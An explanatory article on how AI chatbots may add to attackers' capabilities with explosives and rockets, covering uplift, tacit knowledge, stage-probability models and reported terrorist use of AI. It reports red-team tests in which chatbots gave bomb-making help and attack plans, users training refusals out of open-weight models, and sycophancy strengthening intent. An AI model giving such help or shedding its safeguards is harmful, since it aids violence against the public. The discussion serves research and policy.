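# AI and Dual-Use Knowledge in Explosives and Space Technology

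## What dual-use knowledge is in explosives and space technology

Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate purposes but can also help someone cause serious harm. Explosives engineering and rocketry are two long-standing examples. Quarries need explosives and weather satellites need rockets, but armies and terrorists have drawn on the same chemistry and physics. Learning either subject used to take books, courses and colleagues. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now explain technical material at any level the user wants, combine it from scattered sources and help work out why something failed. This helps mining students and satellite engineers, and it might also help someone planning an attack. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how much difference that help makes.

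### Two meanings of "dual use"

In export control law, "dual use" describes goods and know-how with both civil and military applications. In research ethics, it describes work that promises a benefit but also carries a serious risk. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes the first meaning from US export regulations and the second from a 2004 US National Research Council report on biological research, which dealt with results that someone could turn directly against public health, the environment or national security.

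The term "dual-use" can be read loosely enough to cover almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which every household needs and which accounts for at least half of knife crimes, though nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. One remedy they suggest is to reserve the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That definition fits a pathogen or a long-range missile well, but it fits a home-made bomb less well, because the bomb does its damage once and in one place, even if it kills many people. A threshold of serious rather than large-scale harm would include the bomb, although a knife can also kill, so the difference between them is one of degree.

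### Explosives in ordinary use

Most explosives are used for civilian purposes. Coal mining has been their main use in the United States, followed by construction, quarrying and other mining, according to the US Geological Survey's *Explosives Statistics and Information*. An older report from the agency, the *2006 Minerals Yearbook* (2007), put 2006 US sales at 3.16 million tonnes, with 65% going to coal mines, and recorded sales in every state except Delaware. Demolition crews use explosives to bring down buildings, and demining teams often destroy a mine by setting off a charge beside it.

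Spacecraft also carry small explosive devices, which separate rocket stages and work in emergency escape and landing systems. In the chapter *Pyrotechnic Safety*, Van Tassel, a NASA explosives safety officer, writes that Apollo engineers chose to call these devices "pyrotechnics" rather than "ordnance". The new name marked a difference in purpose, but the engineering still involved propellants and explosives.

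All these trades need to know how to keep an explosive stable, how to set it off at the right moment and what the blast will do to its surroundings. Some people need to know about weapons in particular. A bomb-disposal officer has to understand improvised explosive devices, which are bombs made outside military or industrial production. Shops and chemical suppliers have to recognise suspicious orders for precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that can also be made into explosives. Governments may restrict their sale. A professional, a student, a novelist and an attacker might all ask about any of this in the same words.

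### Launch vehicles and missiles

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload into space. A ballistic missile is a rocket that carries a warhead and follows an arc down to its target after its engines stop. Both need propulsion, a structure light enough to fly and strong enough to survive the flight, and guidance to measure and correct their path. Teaching material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists a warhead, a propulsion system and a guidance section among the parts of nearly every missile. The same list would describe a launch vehicle if a satellite replaced the warhead.

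Thirty-five states coordinate their export controls through the Missile Technology Control Regime, which puts ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and the sounding rockets that carry scientific instruments in the same top category.

The overlap is limited because launch vehicles and ballistic missiles have different engineering requirements, as Kolja Brockmann and Markus Schiller (2023) explain in a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A launch vehicle must reach about 7.8 kilometres per second to keep a satellite in a low orbit 160 kilometres up. A ballistic missile doesn't need to go that fast, so it can carry less propellant and its designers have more room for error. In other respects, the missile is harder to design. It must hit a chosen point very precisely, whereas launch vehicles have traditionally needed less accuracy. A few soldiers may also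 have to fire it in any weather and under attack, while a launch team can spend months preparing and then wait for good weather. Armies also want missiles in quantity, tested and stored in advance.

Engineers have converted many ballistic missiles into launch vehicles, beginning with the one that carried the first satellite in 1957, but no one has used a launch vehicle directly as a missile. Brockmann and Schiller think a state or armed group is more likely to take a specific technology or piece of know-how from a commercial firm to overcome an obstacle in its own missile programme.

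Many more companies now have knowledge that others could acquire and use to build missiles. *The Expansion of the NewSpace Industry and Missile Technology Proliferation Risks* (Brockmann and Héau, 2024) counted 118 active projects to develop small launch vehicles, run by at least 111 companies in 28 states. Some of these companies fail, and their engineers take what they know to their next employer. Several of the companies are also developing rockets that can launch at short notice from many locations, which makes their designs more like those of missiles.

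*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses the term "distinguishability", from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, for how easily an outsider can tell peaceful uses of a technology from military ones. It gives space technology as a case where distinguishability is low, because other states are often unsure what a deployment is for. Brockmann and Schiller are more optimistic about rockets still in development, because the engineering choices reveal the purpose to an analyst who can examine them. Both can be right, depending on how much of the design is available to examine. A chatbot usually receives only a single question, such as how a guidance system corrects its errors, which includes none of the hundreds of choices in a finished design.

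### What a harmful project needs

To do harm with explosives or rockets, a person needs intent, information about how to do it, practical skill, materials and equipment, and a way to avoid detection until the harm is done. Failing at any one of these can end the project, so some risk estimates multiply the chances of succeeding at each.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for AI developers, similarly treats misuse risk as depending on the model, the motives, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse it, and society's defences. Serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The draft adds that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than the model does. Its opening examples of misuse are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks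 and abusive imagery, and do not include conventional explosives.

Of the five needs, a chatbot most directly affects information. It can gather information scattered across many documents, explain it in plain language and answer follow-up questions that a textbook leaves open. Much of this material is already on the internet, so the chatbot's advantage is speed and answers fitted to the user's situation. A chatbot can also be wrong, and a beginner would have trouble noticing its mistakes.

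Practical skill is a harder case because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions convey poorly. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing such knowledge inside companies, starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions, and that they acquire it by practising alongside someone more experienced.

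*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Models that accept images and sound can also comment on work as the user does it. Still, diagnosing a fault from a description is only part of practical skill. The person at the bench has to notice the fault, describe it properly and have the manual skill to fix it. The virology result also does not necessarily carry over to a workshop or a rocket test stand.

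A chatbot may be able to explain what a supplier will ask for, but it cannot provide the materials. The supplier can still refuse the sale, and equipment still costs money. Bengio and colleagues report that, for biological and chemical weapons, some experts see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as significant remaining obstacles for people without training in the field. The obstacles are much larger for rockets than for explosives, since a lone attacker may attempt a bomb, while a launch vehicle is normally the work of a company or a state.

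The intent to cause harm starts with the person, but a chatbot might strengthen it, because these models tend to flatter and agree with their users, or might dissuade the person. Using a chatbot can also make someone easier or harder to detect, depending on where the model runs. A conversation with a commercial chatbot passes through the provider's servers, where the company may notice it and investigators may later obtain it. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such record with a provider.

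### Uplift, refusals and open models

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with AI than with other available resources. For example, suppose 100 people with no training each get a car that will not start, a repair manual and a search engine, and 40 of them get the car running by evening. Another 100 similar people get the same things plus a chatbot, and 55 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers use two groups because anyone who did the repair twice would have learned from the first attempt.

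The chatbot's measured benefit depends on what the first group was given. If that group had received no manual and no search engine, perhaps only ten would have succeeded, and the chatbot would seem to have added 45 points. The benefit also depends on who takes part. A trained mechanic might gain little, already knowing most of the answers, or might gain more than a novice by asking better questions. Bengio and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about weapons, where researchers still debate whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in people who could not have started without it.

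Uplift also differs from marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a particular model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new chatbot could give large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

Developers try to limit harmful uplift with safeguards, which are measures against misuse. These include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts, and removal of dangerous material from the training data. The most visible safeguard is refusal, when a model declines a request that appears harmful. Harmful requests are difficult to identify in dual-use subjects because a demolition engineer's question can resemble an attacker's. A model that answers everyone will sometimes help an attacker, but refusing the engineer is also an error, called an over-refusal.

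Whether a model refuses also depends on who controls it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can train away its tendency to refuse, producing a safety-stripped model, and run it where no company sees the conversation. Open weights also let researchers study a model closely and firms keep confidential work in-house.

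### Where the disagreements lie

People hold four views on these facts. The first is that AI already lowers the barrier to attacks, because it gives people without expertise the explanations and troubleshooting they lacked. The second, held in response, is that materials and skill matter more than information. The third is that weapons of mass destruction should come first, which means focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and giving less attention to the explosives that the longer abbreviation CBRNE adds. The fourth is that technical knowledge should stay open, because restrictions affect many legitimate users in order to hinder a few dangerous ones.

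The four part company over five questions:

- whether AI helps novices more than a search engine does;
- what AI contributed to known plots and attacks;
- how much AI helps with rockets and spacecraft;
- how well refusals and other safeguards work;
- what research policy, export controls and criminal law cover, including the rules on technical data, the information someone needs to design, make or use a controlled item.

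## The view that AI already lowers the barrier to attacks

Far more people want to commit mass violence than know how to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has held extremists back more than a lack of motivation, and that chatbots are beginning to supply the capability. Klempner works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, but people without a commercial interest hold the same view.

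Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which announced its test of 27 AI models, Hadley said that many of them gave "meaningful help" towards making a bomb or planning an attack in reply to simple questions. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). In a statement carried by HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she called terrorist use of AI "a present and growing national security threat". Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, thinks a major AI-assisted attack is a matter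 of "when — not if" unless Congress acts (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

The claim is more modest than some of these phrases suggest. Hadley has also said that terrorists use AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", as quoted in Thred's *Terrorists are leveraging AI and it's becoming harder to stay ahead*. On this account, the attacks stay much the same but take less time to prepare and fail less often.

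### From pandemics to bombs

The argument first attracted attention in connection with biology. Hassan (2023), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery by Chair Maggie Hassan*, predicted that bad actors would use AI and other new technologies to launch more frequent and more severe attacks. Hassan thought Congress had neglected the danger of AI help with unconventional weapons.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students and instructors without graduate training in science had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, up to 25 questions, and they also used several weaker chatbots. Within the hour, the chatbots had named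 candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols and given advice on obtaining what the protocols required. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make viruses able to cause a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

The exercise was weak evidence of uplift, and its organisers described it as qualitative rather than rigorous. Every group had chatbots, and the students could also search the web on their own devices, so there is no way to tell how far a group with only a search engine would have got. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, which gave them a head start over a real novice. Nobody attempted laboratory work, and the students did not even have time to go through a protocol with the chatbot.

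Soice and colleagues also accepted that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses could cause a pandemic, and less to weaknesses in the models. A similar lack of public knowledge does not protect against the misuse of explosives, because their chemistry has been in print for more than a century. The models have also improved a great deal since 2023. Someone persuaded by the MIT argument about viruses would therefore have more reason to worry about bombs, where a person with no background needs help with fewer and easier steps.

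### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

The argument about bombs depends on several kinds of help, which are easier to see in a harmless project. Suppose someone who has never repaired anything wants to fix a grandparent's 1950s sewing machine.

The information exists but is scattered across sources such as a scanned manual for a similar model, a forum thread about the motor, and a video that covers half the job. A search engine finds these, but the reader still has to compare them and work out the order of the steps. A chatbot can combine them into one set of instructions.

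Some of the published advice will also be wrong. An experienced repairer would spot the bad advice, but a beginner can't tell which of two confident strangers on a forum is right. A model has learned from many accounts of similar repairs, so it will often give the version that most of them support and can explain why the others differ. This helps when most accounts are right, but not when they have all copied the same mistake.

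The next difference is how well the answer fits the user's situation. Instructions are written for a standard machine, standard tools and ordinary cotton, while this user has a replacement motor, two screwdrivers and a pair of jeans to mend. A search engine can find an answer for that combination only if somebody has already written one. A chatbot can adapt the general instructions to it, and adapt them again when the user finds that a part is missing.

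A chatbot can also explain the result in whatever language and at whatever level the user needs. Translation software could already turn an Italian manual into English, but it could not answer questions about what the text meant. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, imagines militants who capture a weapon they cannot operate, find a manual and a training video in two foreign languages, and have AI translate both into their own.

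Klempner thinks diagnosis is the most important kind of help. Suppose a beginner's sewing machine runs but leaves loops of thread on the underside of the cloth. The usual cause is an upper thread that is too loose or has missed a guide, but the beginner naturally looks underneath, at the bobbin. Searching works if the user happens to describe the symptom in the same words as someone who has solved the problem. A chatbot can ask what the loops look like, suggest something to check and revise its guess based on the result. Klempner writes that a leading model "may be able to" explain why a particular attempt failed, which a manual cannot do.

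In the past, a beginner who wanted all of this needed a teacher, a colleague or, for an attacker, an accomplice with the right training. Finding one takes time, and an attacker who approaches the wrong person may be reported to the police. Klempner cites research on people who plotted or carried out terrorist attacks alone from 1990 to 2012, which classed 52.9% of them as socially isolated. Those who were isolated had the most trouble finding an expert, so they may gain the most from a chatbot that acts as a mentor.

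Juelich and Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, describe this everyday support as more typical of terrorist groups' use of AI than exotic weapons programmes. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" that answers everyday questions and troubleshoots problems. A former fighter told Juelich that the reason for using it was that "trial and error can kill you." Hersman stresses that AI can remove obstacles that have traditionally complicated attacks.

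### Why small gains might matter

Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional guns and explosives, according to Breaking Defense, and Brobst thinks technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons their attacks fail. If so, modest help from AI could allow some attacks to succeed that would otherwise fail, even without turning beginners into experts.

The number of people involved also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, which gives ten attacks on average. If AI raised the chance to 1.5%, there would be fifteen. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, an experiment would need about 7,700 people in each group. A study of a few hundred volunteers could therefore find no clear effect even if AI seriously increased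 the number of attacks.

Klempner also argues that each time the effort a plot requires doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers give up. The number who persist would then be inversely proportional to the effort, so cutting the total effort by a fifth would increase that number by a quarter. Real people are unlikely to follow so neat a curve, but the general direction is plausible, since frustration makes people abandon most projects. The size of the effect also depends on how much of the effort goes into finding things out. If that takes up 30% of a plot's effort and a chatbot halves it, the total falls by only 15%, and about 18% more people persist.

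After a demonstration showed members of Congress what chatbots would help with, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee's cyber subcommittee, said that it "just increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this".

Brian Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, compares AI's effect on terrorism to its effect on programming. AI has made strong engineers more productive, but it has also turned mediocre engineers into good ones and let people with no training build working software. Fishman thinks that helping the less skilled is as revolutionary as helping the most skilled. He co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, and discloses this commercial interest. The comparison is useful up to a point. A novice programmer can run the code, paste the error message back into the chatbot and try again within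 seconds, at no cost, whereas work with physical materials is slower and more expensive, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

Brobst compares past attacks to argue that better knowledge makes attacks deadlier. One bombing in the United States killed five people, by Brobst's count, and another killed 168. Brobst attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison supports the claim that knowledge affects how many people die, but it does less to show that AI is important. The deadlier attack took place in the 1990s, before chatbots existed, and its perpetrators learned from military training and printed manuals. The less deadly bombers used instructions from a jihadist magazine. Training and practice, which a chatbot cannot fully replace, may explain part of the difference.

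Organised groups can train people to use AI well, while a lone attacker has to start from nothing. Brobst reports that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and offers training in person. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), which summarises Juelich's report, Boko Haram has dedicated AI teams, lets only trusted and trained operators use the technology, and has brought in trainers from other countries. One skilled operator can then ask questions for many fighters, and the group keeps what the operator learns.

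Unlike novices, these groups already have people who know how to build weapons. AI makes them faster or more accurate, but it may not lower the barrier to entry. Showing that AI helps experienced attackers takes different evidence from showing that it enables novices, and holders of this view often cite examples of one in support of the other. For rockets, only the help to experienced groups is realistic, since the work needs an organisation with engineers and money. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, reported on findings about that kind of user by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

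### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the chatbot's answers are correct, or at least correct more often than the attacker's alternatives. They are not always correct. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got four leading chatbots to produce attack plans in covert tests. It judged the plans viable but found, after consulting experts and visiting sites, that some details of the surroundings were wrong, as Mascaro reports. An attacker could find such errors by visiting the site, though this would take time and might attract attention.

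Errors in technical instructions for explosives are harder to find because a test may injure the person doing it or alert the neighbours. The former fighter's remark about trial and error therefore has two implications. Accurate advice is worth more when mistakes are deadly, but so is the ability to recognise bad advice, which novices lack. Asking the chatbot to check its own answer only partly helps, because it may repeat the mistake. An experienced bomb-maker is more likely to catch it, which is another reason to expect groups to benefit before loners do.

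The user must also be able to act on the answer. Klempner firmly believes in the risk but largely concedes that this is difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and determination but still failed often, because getting a working result from a written protocol takes tacit knowledge. Klempner argues that a model can now help supply some of that knowledge by diagnosing problems. How much it can help probably varies with the task. A simple conventional attack requires less tacit knowledge than a chemical weapon, so the assumption that a user can act on the answer is easier to accept for explosives.

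But if conventional attacks need little skill, few of the people who want to commit one need a chatbot's help. AI would make the most difference to projects that are too hard for many people with only a search engine, but easy enough that they could succeed with more information. Some kinds of bomb-making may fall in that range, but nobody has shown how many plots do. Brobst can reply that AI might still make an easy attack deadlier, even if the attack would have happened anyway.

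Last, the argument holds only if AI makes a difference compared with what the person could have found without it. In an article by the German broadcaster DW, several experts point out that a would-be terrorist can find bomb-making information fairly easily elsewhere on the internet. A research manager at Moonshot, which works on online extremism, asks in the article whether AI gives people anything they could not otherwise get, and whether that makes a real difference.

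Hadley's organisation judged that about a third of the responses in its test gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. It assessed only the text, however, and did not compare people who had the responses with people who had a search engine. Its later test of more than 130 models, covered in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), did not make that comparison either. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, reports in *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) that it has found at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. These plots show that plotters use chatbots, but not whether chatbots help them more than a search engine would, and some of them would have got just as far with a search engine a few years ago.

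Brobst and Klempner both accept that much of the information is already public. They think that easier access makes people more likely to use it, so that some who could have learned from a library or a search engine, but would have given up, now carry on. This is more plausible than the claim that attackers could not have found the information without AI, but it is also harder to test. A laboratory study can measure whether volunteers complete a task, but the volunteers are not planning attacks, and people who quietly abandon a real plot rarely leave a record. In March, members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks. Their letter described the threats as "not well understood".

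## The view that materials and skill matter more than information

In 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, the US Congress asked the Attorney General to find out how easily the public could get instructions for making bombs. The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone could easily get detailed instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications mostly about bomb-making, and one official found more than 110 texts through a single website. Manuals written for engineers, farmers and soldiers contained equally useful information.

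People who doubt that AI makes much difference argue that instructions were already easy to get thirty years ago, so a shortage of them cannot be what keeps bombings rare. They think plots fail because the plotters can't obtain materials, can't make the device work, or are caught first. In two of the cases the Department described, the plotters had instructions and had started work when the FBI arrested them.

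The Department's report also contains evidence against the sceptics. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions suspects had taken from the internet. Few people were online for most of those years, so the count might have been much higher a decade later. Having instructions does not prove that a suspect used them, but the Department considered it strong circumstantial evidence in many cases. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department had no data on how much of the rise, if any, was due to the spread of instructions. The FBI and the federal firearms and explosives agency still expected published instructions to play "a significant role" in future attacks.

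Information was therefore plentiful, and some attackers used it. The Department could not count the people who read the same texts and gave up. Those are the people Brobst and Klempner expect would benefit from easier access.

### What manuals leave out

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, uses two Greek words to explain why a manual may not be enough. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, which a text can pass on. *Mētis* is practical know-how that comes from experience. Kenney argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* badly, and that this may be one reason al-Qaeda had made so little use of the internet for training.

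The Islamic State's engineers learned bomb-making largely through practice, and made their vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria deadlier by trial and error. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of how the group adopts new technology, that the bombs got worse and killed fewer people towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had died. Whatever the engineers had written down did not make up for their loss.

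The most detailed research on tacit knowledge in weapons programmes concerns nuclear weapons, because several countries have tried to build similar weapons and historians can compare their efforts. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against joining the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the first atomic bomb would not be hard enough. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

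Later programmes had trouble even with good documents. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, blames their inexperience but adds that they had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs, so missing know-how was not the only cause. Pakistan is perhaps a better example. News reports suggest that China gave it blueprints and enough nuclear material for two bombs in 1982, yet this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

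Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it makes early failures more common, raises the cost and adds years. A government can pay for the failures and wait. A home-made bomb is far easier to build, but the first failure could still end a lone bomb-maker's project.

Tacit knowledge can also become less tacit over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. AI could do something similar for fault-finding, as Klempner argues. Kenney was writing about an internet that could not suggest why a particular attempt had failed. This weakens the older evidence about diagnosis more than the evidence about manual skill.

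For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year consulting specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They concluded that AI was bringing evolution rather than revolution, partly because it can directly help only with work that someone has turned into data or automated. They also said AI could help with the physical work through 3D printers and other digitally controlled equipment. The specialists were looking five to ten years ahead, but they based their forecasts on models from 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's.

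### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore later ran an experiment to see how far a small team could get using public information. American analysts in the early 1960s worried about the "Nth country", the next state that might acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

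According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work but had to avoid secret information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no member's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The managers expected the project to last a year, but it took three and ended in 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

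Unlike the wartime scientists, Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. They were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory hired selectively and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

They never built the weapon, however, and the experiment estimated that producing the nuclear material would have been the major expense. The plant would have cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus around $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design, by contrast, had taken about three person-years. The National Security Archive still regards access to the material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

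This strongly supports the sceptics where materials are very scarce, but supports them less for conventional explosives, whose ingredients have many ordinary uses. The experiment also showed that public sources were enough only for people who could interpret them, and that few people could. An AI model might make that ability much more common and shorten the three years of design, but production would still need the several hundred workers.

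### Multiplying the stages

A simple calculation makes the sceptics' argument more precise. Suppose that a bomb plot has four stages (information, materials, construction and secrecy) and fails if the plotter fails at any of them. If the stages are independent, the plot's chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each stage. The figures below are invented.

| | Information | Materials | Construction | Secrecy | Chance of success |
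|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Better information | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Perfect information | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Better information and construction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

Even a chatbot that gave every plotter all the information they needed could only double the chance of success, because the other three stages would still stop 98% of them. Perfect help with construction would multiply the chance of success by five, because that stage starts at 0.2. In general, help with one stage can multiply the overall chance by no more than one divided by that stage's starting figure. An AI system that could coach someone through practical work would therefore be more worrying than one that only explained the theory.

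The limit on how much information can help also depends on the starting figure. If information started at 0.1, because beginners can't tell good instructions from bad or can't follow them, perfect information would multiply the chance of success by ten. The 1997 report supports a high figure for finding instructions, but the Department did not examine whether a beginner could follow them.

Even if limited materials and skill keep each attacker's chance of success low, serious harm can result when many people try. Among 1,000 would-be attackers, a rise in that chance from 0.01 to 0.018 means eighteen successful attacks on average instead of ten.

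The political scientist John Mueller applied the same method to nuclear terrorism in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He listed 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a successful nuclear attack. If the group had a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which Mueller considered generous, it would succeed less than once in a million attempts. If the chance were one in three, it would succeed less than once in three billion.

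Multiplying so many guesses can produce almost any answer. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They think there is too little data for such a figure to mean much, and that models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. The result also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the plot into. If the analyst splits a step with a 50% chance of success into two and gives each part a 50% chance, the answer falls by half, although the plot is no harder than before. Each part would need a chance of about 71% to leave the answer unchanged.

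Downes and Hobbs note that conventional terrorism has left much more data. But the chance of passing each stage is hard to estimate from records of attacks, so the four figures in the table are guesses for bombs too.

### When the stages affect one another

In practice, the stages are not independent, partly because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 would-be attackers are capable, with chances of 0.9 for information, 0.6 for materials, 0.6 for construction and 0.5 for secrecy. The other 800 have chances of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The average at each stage is the same as in the first row of the table, but about 34 people now succeed instead of ten, and all but one or two come from the capable group. If a chatbot raises everyone's chance for information to 0.9, the total rises only to 36, because most of the people it has informed still can't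 get the materials or build anything that works.

That supports the sceptics, but information can also help in the later stages. A plotter who understands the subject may waste fewer materials, make fewer construction mistakes and attract less attention. If better information also raised each of the other three chances by a tenth, the overall chance would rise from 0.01 to about 0.024, above the supposed ceiling of 0.02. So the ceiling applies only if a chatbot's help ends when the practical work begins.

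The calculation also gives each plotter only one try. Someone with a 0.2 chance of building a working device on each try would have about a 0.49 chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, and a chatbot that diagnosed each failure could improve the later tries. But every try uses up materials and time, and an individual can rarely keep going after as many failures as a state can.

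The number of steps in an attack affects who is most likely to carry it out. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. When the chain is long, the most likely attacker is a powerful one, such as a government, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weaker actors quickly become the more likely attackers. The same reasoning suggests that unskilled individuals matter more for bombs, which take relatively few steps, than for launch vehicles, which take many.

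### How the Islamic State uses AI

Terrorists' use of AI so far gives the sceptics some support. Broekaert and Clarke searched the public channels of the Islamic State's main chat server in five languages and studied its supporters' other output. They found that supporters used AI mostly for propaganda images, news bulletins and translation. Some discussed asking chatbots about explosives or drone code, but Broekaert and Clarke saw more ideas being discussed than results, and could not tell whether any of the advice had worked.

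The group's own guidance was not very advanced either. In June 2025, the magazine of its Afghan branch told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, but the publisher soon withdrew the statement as a mistake. The accompanying advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology and included a suggestion to ask a chatbot for halal business ideas. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI has extended the group's existing practices without transforming them. However, they had no access to private chats, where a competent plotter would be more likely to talk.

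However, they consider it almost certain that more would-be attackers will ask chatbots for personal advice, and they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up. AI might also increase the number of attempts, which the stage model leaves out. If 1,500 people tried instead of 1,000, each with a 0.018 chance, 27 would succeed on average instead of 18. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many of the newcomers would be people the difficulty had previously deterred, and they would fail more often.

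The effect on secrecy is harder to predict. Broekaert and Clarke cite Jacob Shapiro's argument that terrorists face a trade-off between planning and security. Planning requires communication, but the authorities might intercept any message. The Islamic State has used "virtual planners", operatives who coach attackers online, and a chatbot could take over some of that work. The attacker would then have one fewer accomplice who might be an informer.

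However, chatbot conversations also leave records. Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025, and investigators found ChatGPT conversations that included violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. If such records halved the chance of staying undetected, from 0.5 to 0.25, a plotter with better information would succeed with a probability of 0.009, slightly less than someone who had never used AI. This effect depends on someone acting on the records. OpenAI flagged the attacker's conversations before a 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to respond properly.

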